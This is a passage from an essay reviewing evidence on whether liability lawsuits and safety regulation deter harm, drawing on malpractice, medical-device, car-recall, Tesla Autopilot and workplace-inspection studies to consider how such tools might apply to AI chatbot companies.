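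Other surveys suggest that how well liability deters harm depends on the field. Dewees and Trebilcock (1992), in *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*, thought deterrence was strongest for car accidents and weakest for environmental harm, with mixed results for malpractice and products. Van Rooij and Brownlee called even that survey's evidence on cars inconclusive. In *The Law and Economics of Public Health*, Sloan and Chepke (2007) found evidence of deterrence for businesses that sell alcohol and, to a lesser extent, for drivers. They found little for doctors and thought the benefit of suing drug makers was unproven.

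Dewees and Trebilcock also judged that workers' compensation deterred workplace accidents better than lawsuits had. Employers pay levies that fund the compensation, and injured workers can collect it without winning a lawsuit. An employer whose levy rises with its accident record therefore pays for nearly every injury, which is much closer to the conditions under which firms in Shavell's model take proper care.

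### What happens in experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can assign legal rules at random, so they don't have to account for differences between states. *Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2014) did this with a public-goods game. Players in groups of four could keep their money or pay it into a common pool that benefited everyone, so a selfish player would keep everything and still benefit from the others' contributions. In each round, a random draw determined whether a player could claim damages from another who had contributed too little.

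In the game, contributions still fell over time when damages covered only the claimant's own loss, though more slowly. They held steady when damages covered the whole group's loss, as in a class action, provided that a claim was likely enough. They also held steady when damages were three times the loss. The class-action result lends some support to Allen Frances's hope that class actions will change corporate behaviour, as long as such actions are common. Eisenberg and Engel cautioned that the game leaves out much of real life, including decisions about precautions.

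*Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) surveyed about 700 first-year law students on how likely they were to take various risks, such as letting house guests use a boat without life jackets. One group was told that taking the risk could lead to a criminal fine, another that it could lead to a lawsuit, and a third that it had no legal consequences, while a fourth was told nothing about the law. The prospect of a lawsuit made little or no difference compared with no legal consequences, whereas the prospect of a fine made students more cautious.

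John Goldberg, reviewing the study for Jotwell, objected to its wording. Students in the lawsuit version were told that there were "no laws or rules against" the activity, which they could have taken as permission to do it and pay for any damage. Real negligence law, however, forbids carelessness. A later experiment by Eisenberg and Engel suggests that this difference affects behavior. According to another Jotwell review, players took significantly less risk once they were told publicly what level was socially desirable, even without a penalty.

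Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) compared fines and damages in *Fines versus Damages*. Half of their 308 participants could spend up to 240 points on care, which could lower the chance of an accident from 100% to as little as 20%. An accident cost the victim 300 points, and the person responsible paid 270 points, either to the victim as damages or to a charity as a fine. Someone who wanted only to minimise their own expected cost would have spent 45 points on care in both cases, but participants spent about 25% more on average when the money went to the victim.

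That is the opposite of what the law students' answers suggested. Baumann and colleagues also cite an experiment on lying in which fines seemed to deter better than compensation, so the laboratory evidence doesn't favour either. It also has limited relevance to companies, because people may have taken more care under damages out of guilt or sympathy for the victim, and those feelings may have little influence on how a company sets its budget.

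### Why "inconclusive" does not mean "no effect"

Most of these studies test what happens when a form of liability that was already weak is partly reduced. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that only 2% to 3% of patients negligently injured by doctors file a claim, and that about half of claims lead to payment. Roughly 1% to 1.5% of these patients are therefore paid. The worked example assumed one in ten, and even that was far too few to make the firm buy the real fix.

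If payments cover the full harm and a cap then cuts them by a third, a doctor's expected bill falls from at most 1.5% of the harm to at most 1%. A change that small is unlikely to show up in injury statistics. Caps may not even reduce the number of suits. Donohue and Ho found no evidence that they did in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, and showed that the standard method gave very different answers depending on the details of the model. Other studies have found fewer claims after caps.

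Insurance weakens the effect further. Most doctors carry it, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own claims record, as Engstrom noted on Jotwell. A careless doctor therefore pays about as much as a careful one. In about a quarter of cases, the outcome of a claim is also unrelated to whether the doctor did anything wrong, so careful work protects doctors less reliably.

People also respond to their beliefs about the law, which may be wrong. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite a study in which doctors in Texas feared liability much more than doctors in Denmark and practised more defensive medicine, yet knew the law less well. A reform can't change the behaviour of doctors who don't know about it. Research on crime suggests that punishment begins to deter only when its probability reaches 25% to 40%. If a similar threshold applies to lawsuits, the chance that malpractice leads to one is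 far below it.

Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that studies of state laws often produce imprecise results, which are hard to tell apart from a true absence of effect. If researchers estimated that a reform raised injuries by 5%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way, they would report no significant effect, although the true increase could be as high as 13%.

Sceptics can fairly reply that an effect this hard to detect is probably small. Immunity on military bases is also a much bigger change than a cap on damages, and it did not visibly harm mothers or babies. The evidence rules out large and obvious safety gains from ordinary malpractice liability, at least for doctors. It does not show what stronger or more reliable liability would do, because van Rooij and Brownlee found that few researchers had studied increases in liability.

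### Which field is most like a large AI company?

Liability should influence a large AI company more than it influences a doctor, because the company has lawyers who follow the law closely and a single decision can change the product for every user. Schwartz observed that large manufacturers such as Ford often went without liability insurance and so bore their own losses, and that large institutions should be reasonably good at assessing the risk of being sued. Sage and Underhill expected liability to work better on hospitals than on individual doctors, since most serious errors have more to do with how an organisation works than with one person's carelessness.

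AI companies resemble the corporate boards in the studies of directors, where the evidence for deterrence is clearest, in that they are good at assessing their legal risk. But shareholders can see a loss in the share price, while a user harmed by a chatbot is more like an injured patient, who may not know whether someone else's carelessness or an existing illness was to blame. If chatbot users sue as rarely as patients do, companies that assess their legal risk well will mostly find that it is low.

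In the United States, businesses that sell alcohol can face what is called dram-shop liability. A bar, for example, can be liable if it serves an obviously drunk customer who then injures someone on the road. The bar can see the customer's condition and stop serving, much as a chatbot company can detect signs of suicidal thinking in a conversation and change how the product responds. Sloan and Chepke found that dram-shop liability has a deterrent effect, which is mildly encouraging for chatbot liability. But a crash on the way home from a bar is much easier to trace to its source than most harm from a chatbot.

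Large manufacturers are the closest match overall to AI developers, because they design one product for a mass market and can often absorb their own losses. They are also the group with the least statistical evidence. The survey by Dewees and Trebilcock had only two studies of product damages to draw on, and van Rooij and Brownlee found that the survey's aggregate data supported no useful conclusion. Better evidence on manufacturers comes from following particular products through lawsuits, redesigns and recalls.

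## Product lawsuits, redesigns and recalls

Like AI developers, medical device makers sell one design to many people. They also face a large share of American product-liability suits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 to see how they responded when injured patients sued.

The two economists divided the firms' products into 2,089 narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves. They recorded when each firm applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device in each category, then matched these records with mass litigation. When many people sue over the same device in different federal districts, a judicial panel can send the cases to a single judge, who handles everything before trial. The firms faced 37 of these consolidated litigations, containing 215,483 cases. These litigations involved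 only 16 of the firms and 28 of the 2,089 categories.

### Fewer new devices during a lawsuit

In the litigated categories, the chance that a firm applied to sell a new device was 37% in a year without active litigation. It dropped by about 40% during litigation, to roughly 22%. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to their old level only around the second year after it ended. Competitors selling the same kind of device also slowed down, by about half as much. The defendants did not slow down in their other product lines, and their patent filings did not fall.

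The slowdown in product launches lasted as long as the litigation did, whether a few years or many, which suggests that firms were waiting for the case to end and not just pausing to redesign a dangerous device. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they feared lawyers would present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. The rule against such evidence varies from state to state, and plaintiffs' lawyers can use a redesign in other ways, so the rule reassures companies less than intended.

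Patients may keep receiving an older device for years because of this. The delay should be shorter for chatbots, which a company can change in days and without FDA clearance.

### Safer devices afterwards

Devices that firms introduced during litigation had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths than those introduced before it, and a smaller share of the reports involved an injury or death. Both figures fell further for devices introduced after the litigation ended.

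Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so a device that doctors had largely stopped using would look safer than it was. The share of reports that were serious partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend directly on the number of patients. But even if the devices were no safer, that share would fall if doctors avoided using them on their sickest patients or if hospitals reported more minor faults.

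The economists therefore also searched patent titles and abstracts for words about safety or failure. During litigation, firms were more likely to file such patents, and these made up a larger share of their filings. The effect disappeared after the litigation ended. Filing such a patent doesn't show that a product became safer, but the patent results agree with the injury reports, which have different weaknesses.

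This is better evidence of substantive fixes than anything in the malpractice studies, but it's still modest. Litigation often comes with recalls, and the FDA or doctors' own alarm about the devices may have caused some of the improvement.

### How the regulator changes the number of lawsuits

Device makers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a public database. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the database for defects and potential clients. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the FDA let the makers of about 100 kinds of device file summary reports that it did not publish. This programme received 5.8 million reports and was so obscure that a former FDA commissioner had not heard of it.

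Galasso and Luo used this administrative accident to test whether public information leads to lawsuits. More public reports made litigation over a device more likely, but more hidden reports made no difference. In Shavell's model, publishing the reports raises q, the chance that a victim sues. A regulator can therefore strengthen liability without fining anyone, by making companies disclose injuries. But companies may report less if they expect each report to bring a lawsuit, which is one reason US law generally keeps mandatory device reports out of evidence.

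A regulator's approval can also block lawsuits through preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law. The FDA requires clinical evidence before it approves the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, but most moderate-risk devices, such as X-ray machines, need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full approval protects a device's manufacturer from state-law claims about whatever the FDA has reviewed, typically the design. Manufacturers could still be sued over devices that had gone through the easier process.

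The ruling created a natural experiment. Lawsuits over the shielded devices fell relative to those over high-risk devices that remained exposed. Among the shielded devices, litigation was also no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits mostly alleged manufacturing faults, which give a firm little reason to hold back a new design. The legal scholars Gentry and McMichael had pointed out in 2020 that the ruling's wording left room for such claims.

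Fewer lawsuits do not necessarily mean more injuries, however. If liability had been preventing much harm, injuries from shielded devices should have risen after the 2008 ruling compared with injuries from exposed ones. Galasso and Luo used the ruling to study product launches and did not make that comparison. Even a finding of no change would be weak evidence about chatbots, because the shielded devices had passed a demanding review before sale. A federal law that blocked state suits against chatbot makers without requiring such a review would remove one form of pressure without replacing it.

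### When the supplier has the money

Liability can also fall on the wrong company. Galasso and Luo summarise their earlier study of jaw implants that harmed patients. After the maker went bankrupt, the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont could lose far more in court than it could earn from selling small amounts of material to implant makers. Large suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation fell sharply across many kinds of implant, although DuPont's own research continued as before.

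A small companion app that rents a model from a large AI developer is in much the same position as the implant maker. If the app company can't pay damages, injured users have a strong reason to sue the developer. The developer might respond by checking its customers more carefully or by no longer supplying companion apps. Ending supply could protect users if the apps are mostly harmful, but careful apps would lose access along with careless ones. Contracts could shift the cost between the companies, as Tsoy expected, but the developer could recover little from a bankrupt customer.

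Other evidence on liability and innovation is more encouraging. In a 1993 study of large US firms in the 1980s, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that firms with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research and development. Another study, by Galasso and Luo, found that inventors patented fewer medical devices when states reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who fear lawsuits may be more willing to buy devices that reduce risk, which could explain this result.

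Viscusi reported in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) that higher liability costs were associated with more research when those costs were low relative to a firm's sales, but with less research when they were very high. He acknowledged that it was hard to tell cause from effect. Research spending is also an indirect measure of safety, since a company can spend heavily on research to make a product more popular.

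Viscusi's verdict on product liability was mostly negative. He compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't and found no difference in a long list of risks, from chemical spills to accidental deaths. He also cited work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked a set of liability reforms to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic over two decades. That result is surprising, and it comes from the same kind of comparison between states that produced such unstable results for malpractice. Many deaths of this sort also have nothing to do with a defective product.

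### Verdicts against car makers

A defect can cost a company more than the damages if the verdict frightens buyers or investors. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, looked for this effect in verdicts from 1985 to 1996. For each of 61 verdicts against car makers, they forecast the next month's sales of the model in question and compared the forecast with actual sales.

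Sales were 1% to 2% below forecast on average, depending on the forecasting method. Individual results varied so widely that this could easily be chance, but a real fall of several per cent could also have gone unnoticed. Share prices moved in the opposite direction to the one expected, rising by about 0.1% after 64 verdicts against American manufacturers and falling by about 0.2% after 116 verdicts in their favour. Both changes are tiny compared with ordinary daily movements.

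The average award was about $13 million, a small sum for a company the size of General Motors. Garber and Adams also suggested that buyers rarely hear about verdicts, and that manufacturers settle the cases most likely to alarm buyers. In a comment published with the study, the economist Daniel Rubinfeld added that investors may have largely anticipated the verdicts. He warned against concluding that lawsuits have no deterrent effect. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product lawsuits in various industries and did find significant falls in share prices, including after newspapers reported on pending cases.

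Another commentator, Sam Peltzman, thought that most cases were "small potatoes" and that nearly all the danger to a company came from a few disasters. His example was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that eventually bankrupted its maker. If he is right, a company has more reason to fear the small chance of a ruinous verdict than a typical one. Garber and Adams thought managers might overestimate that chance because they remember the worst cases. Liability could then influence design more than the average award suggests, though Garber and Adams considered it an imprecise way to change corporate behaviour.

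Garber and Adams did not test whether verdicts led to recalls, but in about four-fifths of the cases in their sales sample, the manufacturer had not recalled the car for a related problem before losing in court. The sales figures don't show whether juries were finding real defects that the regulator had overlooked or blaming cars that were no more dangerous than others.

### Are recalls bigger after a lawsuit?

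Supporters of litigation often claim that recalls that follow lawsuits are, on average, four times larger than other recalls. The figure comes from Reynolds's *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (2017). *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for access to the courts, repeats the figure and adds that most recalls that follow lawsuits involve more dangerous defects. It also credits lawyers with finding defects that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

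A difference in recall size is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the recalls. Lawyers who are paid out of the damages prefer defects that have seriously injured many people, and these tend to be dangerous defects in popular cars. Recalls of those cars would be large whoever discovered the problem. To show that litigation mattered, a researcher would have to compare defects of similar severity in models with similar sales, and check whether those that attracted lawsuits led to recalls sooner.

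A few giant recalls can also distort an average. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. They covered more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, or about 33,000 per recall. Suppose that 25 recalls of that size followed lawsuits, along with one of 2.6 million vehicles, the size of the General Motors ignition-switch recall. The average for the group would be about 132,000, four times the overall average, even though 25 of the 26 recalls were of average size. The fact sheet's list of recalls that followed lawsuits includes both the ignition-switch recall and the recall of Takata's airbags, the largest in the history of the car industry.

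The size of a recall is also a poor measure of how much harm it prevented. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, argued that nobody, including the regulator, NHTSA, knew whether the safety benefits of car recalls justified their cost. A recalled car is no safer until its owner has it repaired, and many owners never do. Congress has ordered NHTSA to find out why owners leave recalled cars unrepaired.

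### The General Motors ignition switch

Individual cases give better evidence that lawsuits can uncover defects. The best-known case began when Brooke Melton died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. The Cobalt's ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags.

Melton's parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for them compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that the company had changed the part without changing its part number. The plaintiffs' lawyer could then question GM's engineers about the change under oath. GM settled in 2013 and began the recall in February 2014. The recall grew from about 800,000 vehicles to more than 2.6 million, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The firm puts the number of deaths at 124.

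NHTSA also had a chance to find the defect. Drivers had complained to the agency for years about stalling cars, and in 2007 its officials considered a formal investigation into airbags that failed to open in these models, but decided against it. Some GM engineers had known since the early 2000s that the switch was faulty. The Meltons' lawyers succeeded because they had one crashed car, a strong motive to explain the crash and the power to demand internal documents.

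But the lawsuit exposed the defect only after many people had died. GM had settled earlier claims over crashes in these cars without recalling them, and if the Meltons had also settled before their engineer compared the switches, the defect might have stayed hidden for longer. The recall took place under federal law, which requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the regulator and repair them free of charge. Because of that law, the defect that private lawyers found led to a recall covering the other 2.6 million cars.

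### Why liability can delay a recall

The threat of lawsuits may also discourage a company from recalling a product it knows to be dangerous. Ben-Shahar (2005) pointed out in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that a recall looks like a public confession. It prevents future injuries, and so future lawsuits, but it also alerts people who have already been hurt. Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol already carried a warning on its label, but nobody had sued over it before the company withdrew it, and nearly 15,000 suits followed within a year.

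A hypothetical product has injured 300 people and will injure another 100 if it stays on sale. Each injury causes a $1 million loss, and continued sales would earn the company $5 million, so society would clearly gain from a recall. If one victim in ten sues and wins, whether or not the company recalls the product, the company loses $30 million with a recall and $35 million with continued sales ($40 million in damages less $5 million in profit), so it recalls the product.

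If publicity from a recall leads half the victims to sue and win, the recall costs $150 million and the company keeps selling. The table gives the company's net cost, in millions of dollars, under these and two other conditions. The figures are invented.

| Conditions | Keep selling | Recall now | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim in ten wins either way | 35 | 30 | Recall |
| Half of victims win after a recall, one in ten otherwise | 35 | 150 | Keep selling |
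| The same, with damages doubled | 75 | 300 | Keep selling |
| Half of victims win either way, because the danger will come out anyway | 195 | 150 | Recall |

Doubling the damages makes matters worse by widening the gap between recalling the product and keeping quiet from $115 million to $225 million. Ben-Shahar's central result is that heavier liability after a recall can make recalls rarer and later. He also found that such liability weakens a company's incentive to research the risks of a product already in use, and he concluded that courts should reduce liability for companies that recall products.

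The last row of the table suggests another remedy, which is for a regulator to collect and publish injury reports so that dangers are more likely to be exposed. A company that expects the danger to come out anyway gains nothing by waiting. In the example, it recalls the product if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 72%. By raising that chance, the regulator can make liability a reason to act early instead of keeping quiet.

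There is little direct evidence of how often companies delay recalls for fear of lawsuits, and much of it comes from law firms that defend manufacturers and have an interest in the argument. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025) describes courts that treated a recall soon after a purchase as a sign that the company already knew of the defect. Alston & Bird (2015) warned that class actions over recalls could make manufacturers less open with NHTSA. But IADC's *The Intersection Between Product Compliance and Product Liability* advises companies that a prompt and well-managed recall can help them defeat a proposed class action. One would expect IADC, an association of defence lawyers, to argue instead that lawsuits discourage recalls.

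A lawyer at one car company told Garber and Adams that car engineers fear redesigns, as device makers do. An engineering executive at Chrysler said the threat of lawsuits also discouraged staff from writing honest criticism of existing cars.

Viscusi described how juries can punish companies for studying a risk. One jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over the door latch on a minivan. Chrysler had calculated that a different latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle and decided it wasn't worthwhile. The plaintiff's lawyers presented the calculation as cold-blooded. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against lives even when it had used the regulator's method.

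If every bad test result may end up in front of a jury, a cautious lawyer will advise an AI developer to run fewer tests. This could be a serious problem, because those tests are often the only way to find out how a chatbot treats a vulnerable user. A regulator could remove that choice by making the tests compulsory. AI developers do have an advantage over car makers, because they can often change a model without the announcement that brings in lawsuits, although past victims are then less likely to learn what hurt them.

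### Tesla's driver-assistance software

Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to stay alert, is probably the closest parallel to a chatbot. As with a chatbot, much of the danger depends on how people use the product, and the company can change it in every car at once with a software update.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. The update arrived over the internet, which avoided the main weakness of ordinary recalls, that owners have to visit a garage.

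In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received the software update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse it. Like ChatGPT's parental controls, that part fails the default test. The 20 crashes don't show that the update was cosmetic. Measuring its effect would require comparing crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it, among drivers who behaved in similar ways.

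The courts were slower to act on Autopilot. In 2019 a Tesla driver using it in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone and drove through a junction into a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

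The verdict came six years after the crash and more than a year and a half after the recall, so it cannot have caused the 2023 update, though the lawsuits already under way may have added to the pressure on Tesla. It awarded only money and did not require Tesla to change the software. The award was far larger than the typical one in Garber and Adams's study, but it was only about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue. The verdict's main effect may be on other cases, since lawyers for people hurt in similar crashes can now cite a jury that blamed the software as well as the driver.

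## Studies of whether safety regulation reduces harm

As with malpractice liability, the question is whether fewer people get hurt where regulation applies than in similar places where it doesn't. Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can't answer this. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect have more injuries than average, which makes inspections look harmful. An injury rate that has just spiked also tends to fall on its own, which makes inspections look effective.

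### Inspecting workplaces at random

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. The firms in each pair were in the same industry and region, and every firm had a single site.

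Injuries in the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The plausible range for the fall in injuries is about 2% to 18%. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team had studied.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real injuries fall. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

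Levine and his colleagues found no sign that the safety gains reduced jobs or sales. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The evidence is firmer on jobs, where the plausible range runs from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. For sales, it runs from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the researchers could have missed a substantial loss.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they found comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. But the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

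This design is still stronger than that of most field research on liability. The results are also relevant to combining liability with regulation. These employers already paid for injuries through workers' compensation, which Dewees and Trebilcock thought deterred accidents better than lawsuits had, and inspections reduced injuries further. The firms were small, though, averaging 34 employees, and a small firm's insurance costs may only loosely reflect its own accident record.

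### Which parts of enforcement work

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) assessed 43 studies to find out whether rules, inspections or penalties reduce work injuries. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, the review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not. WSPS's *Systematic literature review on the effects of occupational safety and health* notes that an earlier review by Tompa's team found no clear effect on injuries from introducing safety rules.

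Injuries may fall further after inspections with penalties partly because fined firms differ from the others to begin with. A fined firm usually has a problem to fix, while a firm that is not fined may already have been fairly safe. Injuries would then fall further at the fined firms even if an order to fix the problem would have worked as well as a fine.

A Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, that the effect of fines was uncertain, and that the evidence was of low to very low quality. It also covered interviews in which workers doubted that inspections achieved much, because inspections were rare and employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector.

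Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety*, pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The studies' results varied so widely that this average means little. The two most recent studies gave a combined reduction of 11%, close to the result from California. The 11% figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary inspection achieves.

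Schubert and colleagues reported that high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. Inspections also worked better when they ended in an order to change something or included advice for managers. However, one American study linked lower death rates to inspections and consultations but not to higher average penalties. Another found that companies caught breaking the rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states.

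Voluntary schemes are harder to judge. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry's average. But as Levine told Congress, a firm needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. Members would therefore look safer than other firms even if the programme did nothing.

### Cars, and drivers who feel safer

The largest claims for safety regulation concern cars. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The agency values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion.

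NHTSA estimates how many deaths safety devices prevent, since prevented deaths can't be counted directly. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane describes a statistical model that combines records of fatal crashes with evaluations of how well each device works. Suppose that a device prevents 20% of deaths in a certain kind of crash, and that 80 people died in such crashes in cars that had it. Without the device, 100 would have died, so the estimate is 20 lives saved.

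Manufacturers might have fitted some of this equipment anyway. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separated equipment that makers installed voluntarily from equipment it attributed to the standards. About $6.4 trillion of the $17.3 trillion in benefits came from voluntary installation. The remaining $10.9 trillion is still nearly 19 times what the mandated equipment cost. Most of that is the value placed on life and health, but the economic savings alone, such as medical bills and lost work, were almost four times the cost. These are an agency's estimates of the value of its own rules, and they depend on assumptions about what makers would have done without those rules.

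They also assume that the number of crashes stays the same, at least for devices such as seat belts that protect people only in a crash. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this was a serious mistake because drivers who feel better protected take more risks, which endangers pedestrians and cyclists as well as themselves. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to forecast road deaths from 1966 to 1972, when the first standards came in. Deaths among car occupants were lower than forecast, but deaths among other road users were higher, and he found that the standards saved no lives overall.

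Later researchers mostly confirmed that drivers take more risks in safer cars, but found the effect too small to cancel the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, concluded that the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" the changes in driving. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, but had relied on aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers reacted. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work" and said the continuing debate was about the size of the response.

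In some settings, people respond to safety rules by taking much more risk. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes research on American stock-car racing, where compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but accidents per race went up. Something similar could happen with chatbots if parents who switch on a safety setting then pay less attention to what their child is doing.

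The legal scholar Peter Kahn raised a different objection in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic* (1994), pointing out that product liability expanded at the same time as regulation, so studies of one may pick up the effects of the other. In 1966, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to design cars that protected people in a crash. By 1977, some 30 jurisdictions had recognised such a duty. NHTSA issued most of its major standards in the same decade.

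Robert Crandall and colleagues repeated Peltzman's analysis with nine more years of data and estimated that 18,000 to 22,000 more people would have died in 1981 if cars had remained as dangerous as in 1965. The known performance of the safety equipment could not easily explain that many lives saved, and Kahn suspected that lawsuits accounted for the rest. This is plausible but untested. Liability is unlikely to be why manufacturers installed the earliest equipment, because NHTSA issued its first standards before most courts would have held a manufacturer responsible for leaving it out.

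### Medicine bottles and mattresses

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and household products. According to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities*, deaths of children under five from these products fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018, a drop of 89%.

Child-resistant packaging very probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but the figures have no comparison group, and emergency treatment and the medicines themselves also changed over those decades. Early research on aspirin, which came under the rule in 1972, found no significant effect on poisoning rates and a worrying rise in the number of children swallowing painkillers. Parents may have left stiff caps off the bottles, or stopped hiding medicines they thought were child-proof. Both findings could be right, because one concerns deaths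 and the other poisonings.

The CPSC's 1973 fire standard for mattresses could make much less difference. It required mattresses to resist burning cigarettes, but Kahn cites an estimate that about 80% of those produced already did. The rule could improve at most one new mattress in five, and it did not affect those already in use. The economist Peter Linneman linked the standard to higher mattress prices, although Kahn thought that growing liability might explain part of the increase. A chatbot law that requires what the largest companies already do would have the same limitation. It could still be worthwhile if most of the danger came from the few companies that didn't already meet its requirements.

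### Where regulators fall short

Safety rules often take effect long after the danger appears. In 1972, NHTSA required cars built after August 1975 to protect front-seat occupants automatically, for example with airbags, but manufacturers were still phasing this in during the early 1990s. Kahn also reports that the agency adopted all 50 of its general safety regulations before 1976 and then turned mainly to recalls.

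When regulation is slow, the usual argument is that courts can fill the gap. Rose-Ackerman's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* describes liability as a stop-gap until legislation arrives, and cites a 1968 ruling against General Motors in which the court gave this justification. Delay is therefore a good reason to keep lawsuits available, but a weak reason to prefer them to regulation, since courts can be just as slow, as they were with Tesla's Autopilot.

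Agencies are often short of staff. Schubert and colleagues report that the number of state labour inspectors in Germany fell from 3,600 in 1991 to 2,257 in 2023, and that their annual company inspections fell by almost four-fifths. Of 75 countries with data, 43% cut their inspectorates between 2009 and 2022. Agencies can also lack expertise. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found problems in NHTSA's defect-investigation office in 2015 and 2018.

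Tompa suggests that short-staffed regulators publicise penalties, so that one inspection influences many firms. But the Institute for Work & Health describes the evidence that the mere threat of inspections and penalties prevents injuries as "limited to mixed". The number of inspectors matters less for chatbots, since a few products account for so much of their use. Expertise is the harder problem, because a testing team would need specialists whom the companies also want to hire.

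Industry influence is harder to document. Kahn quotes the vehicle-safety researcher Murray Mackay as saying that most of the early American car standards adopted good industry practice of the time. Mackay blamed the politics of rule-making, which favoured short deadlines and therefore standards that some manufacturers already met. Regulators may have been responding to lobbying, or they may have been sensibly reluctant to demand technology that didn't exist. Copying good practice can also save lives by forcing the worst manufacturers to catch up, and Simons and colleagues credit mandated equipment with 63% of the net benefits of car safety technology. Influence does more damage when it exempts the dangerous product from the rule altogether, and McQue found technology firms seeking such exemptions.

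A rule can also leave companies with no reason to improve on an inadequate safeguard. A child-resistant cap doesn't protect children if a parent forgets to close it. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used* describes a flow restrictor, a small plastic valve that costs pennies and slows the flow of liquid from a medicine bottle. Liquid medicines send roughly 10,000 children a year to US emergency rooms, and an epidemiologist brought drug makers and regulators together in 2008 to promote the valve. It still isn't in general use. A company that uses the required cap has already complied and gains little by adding a second safeguard.

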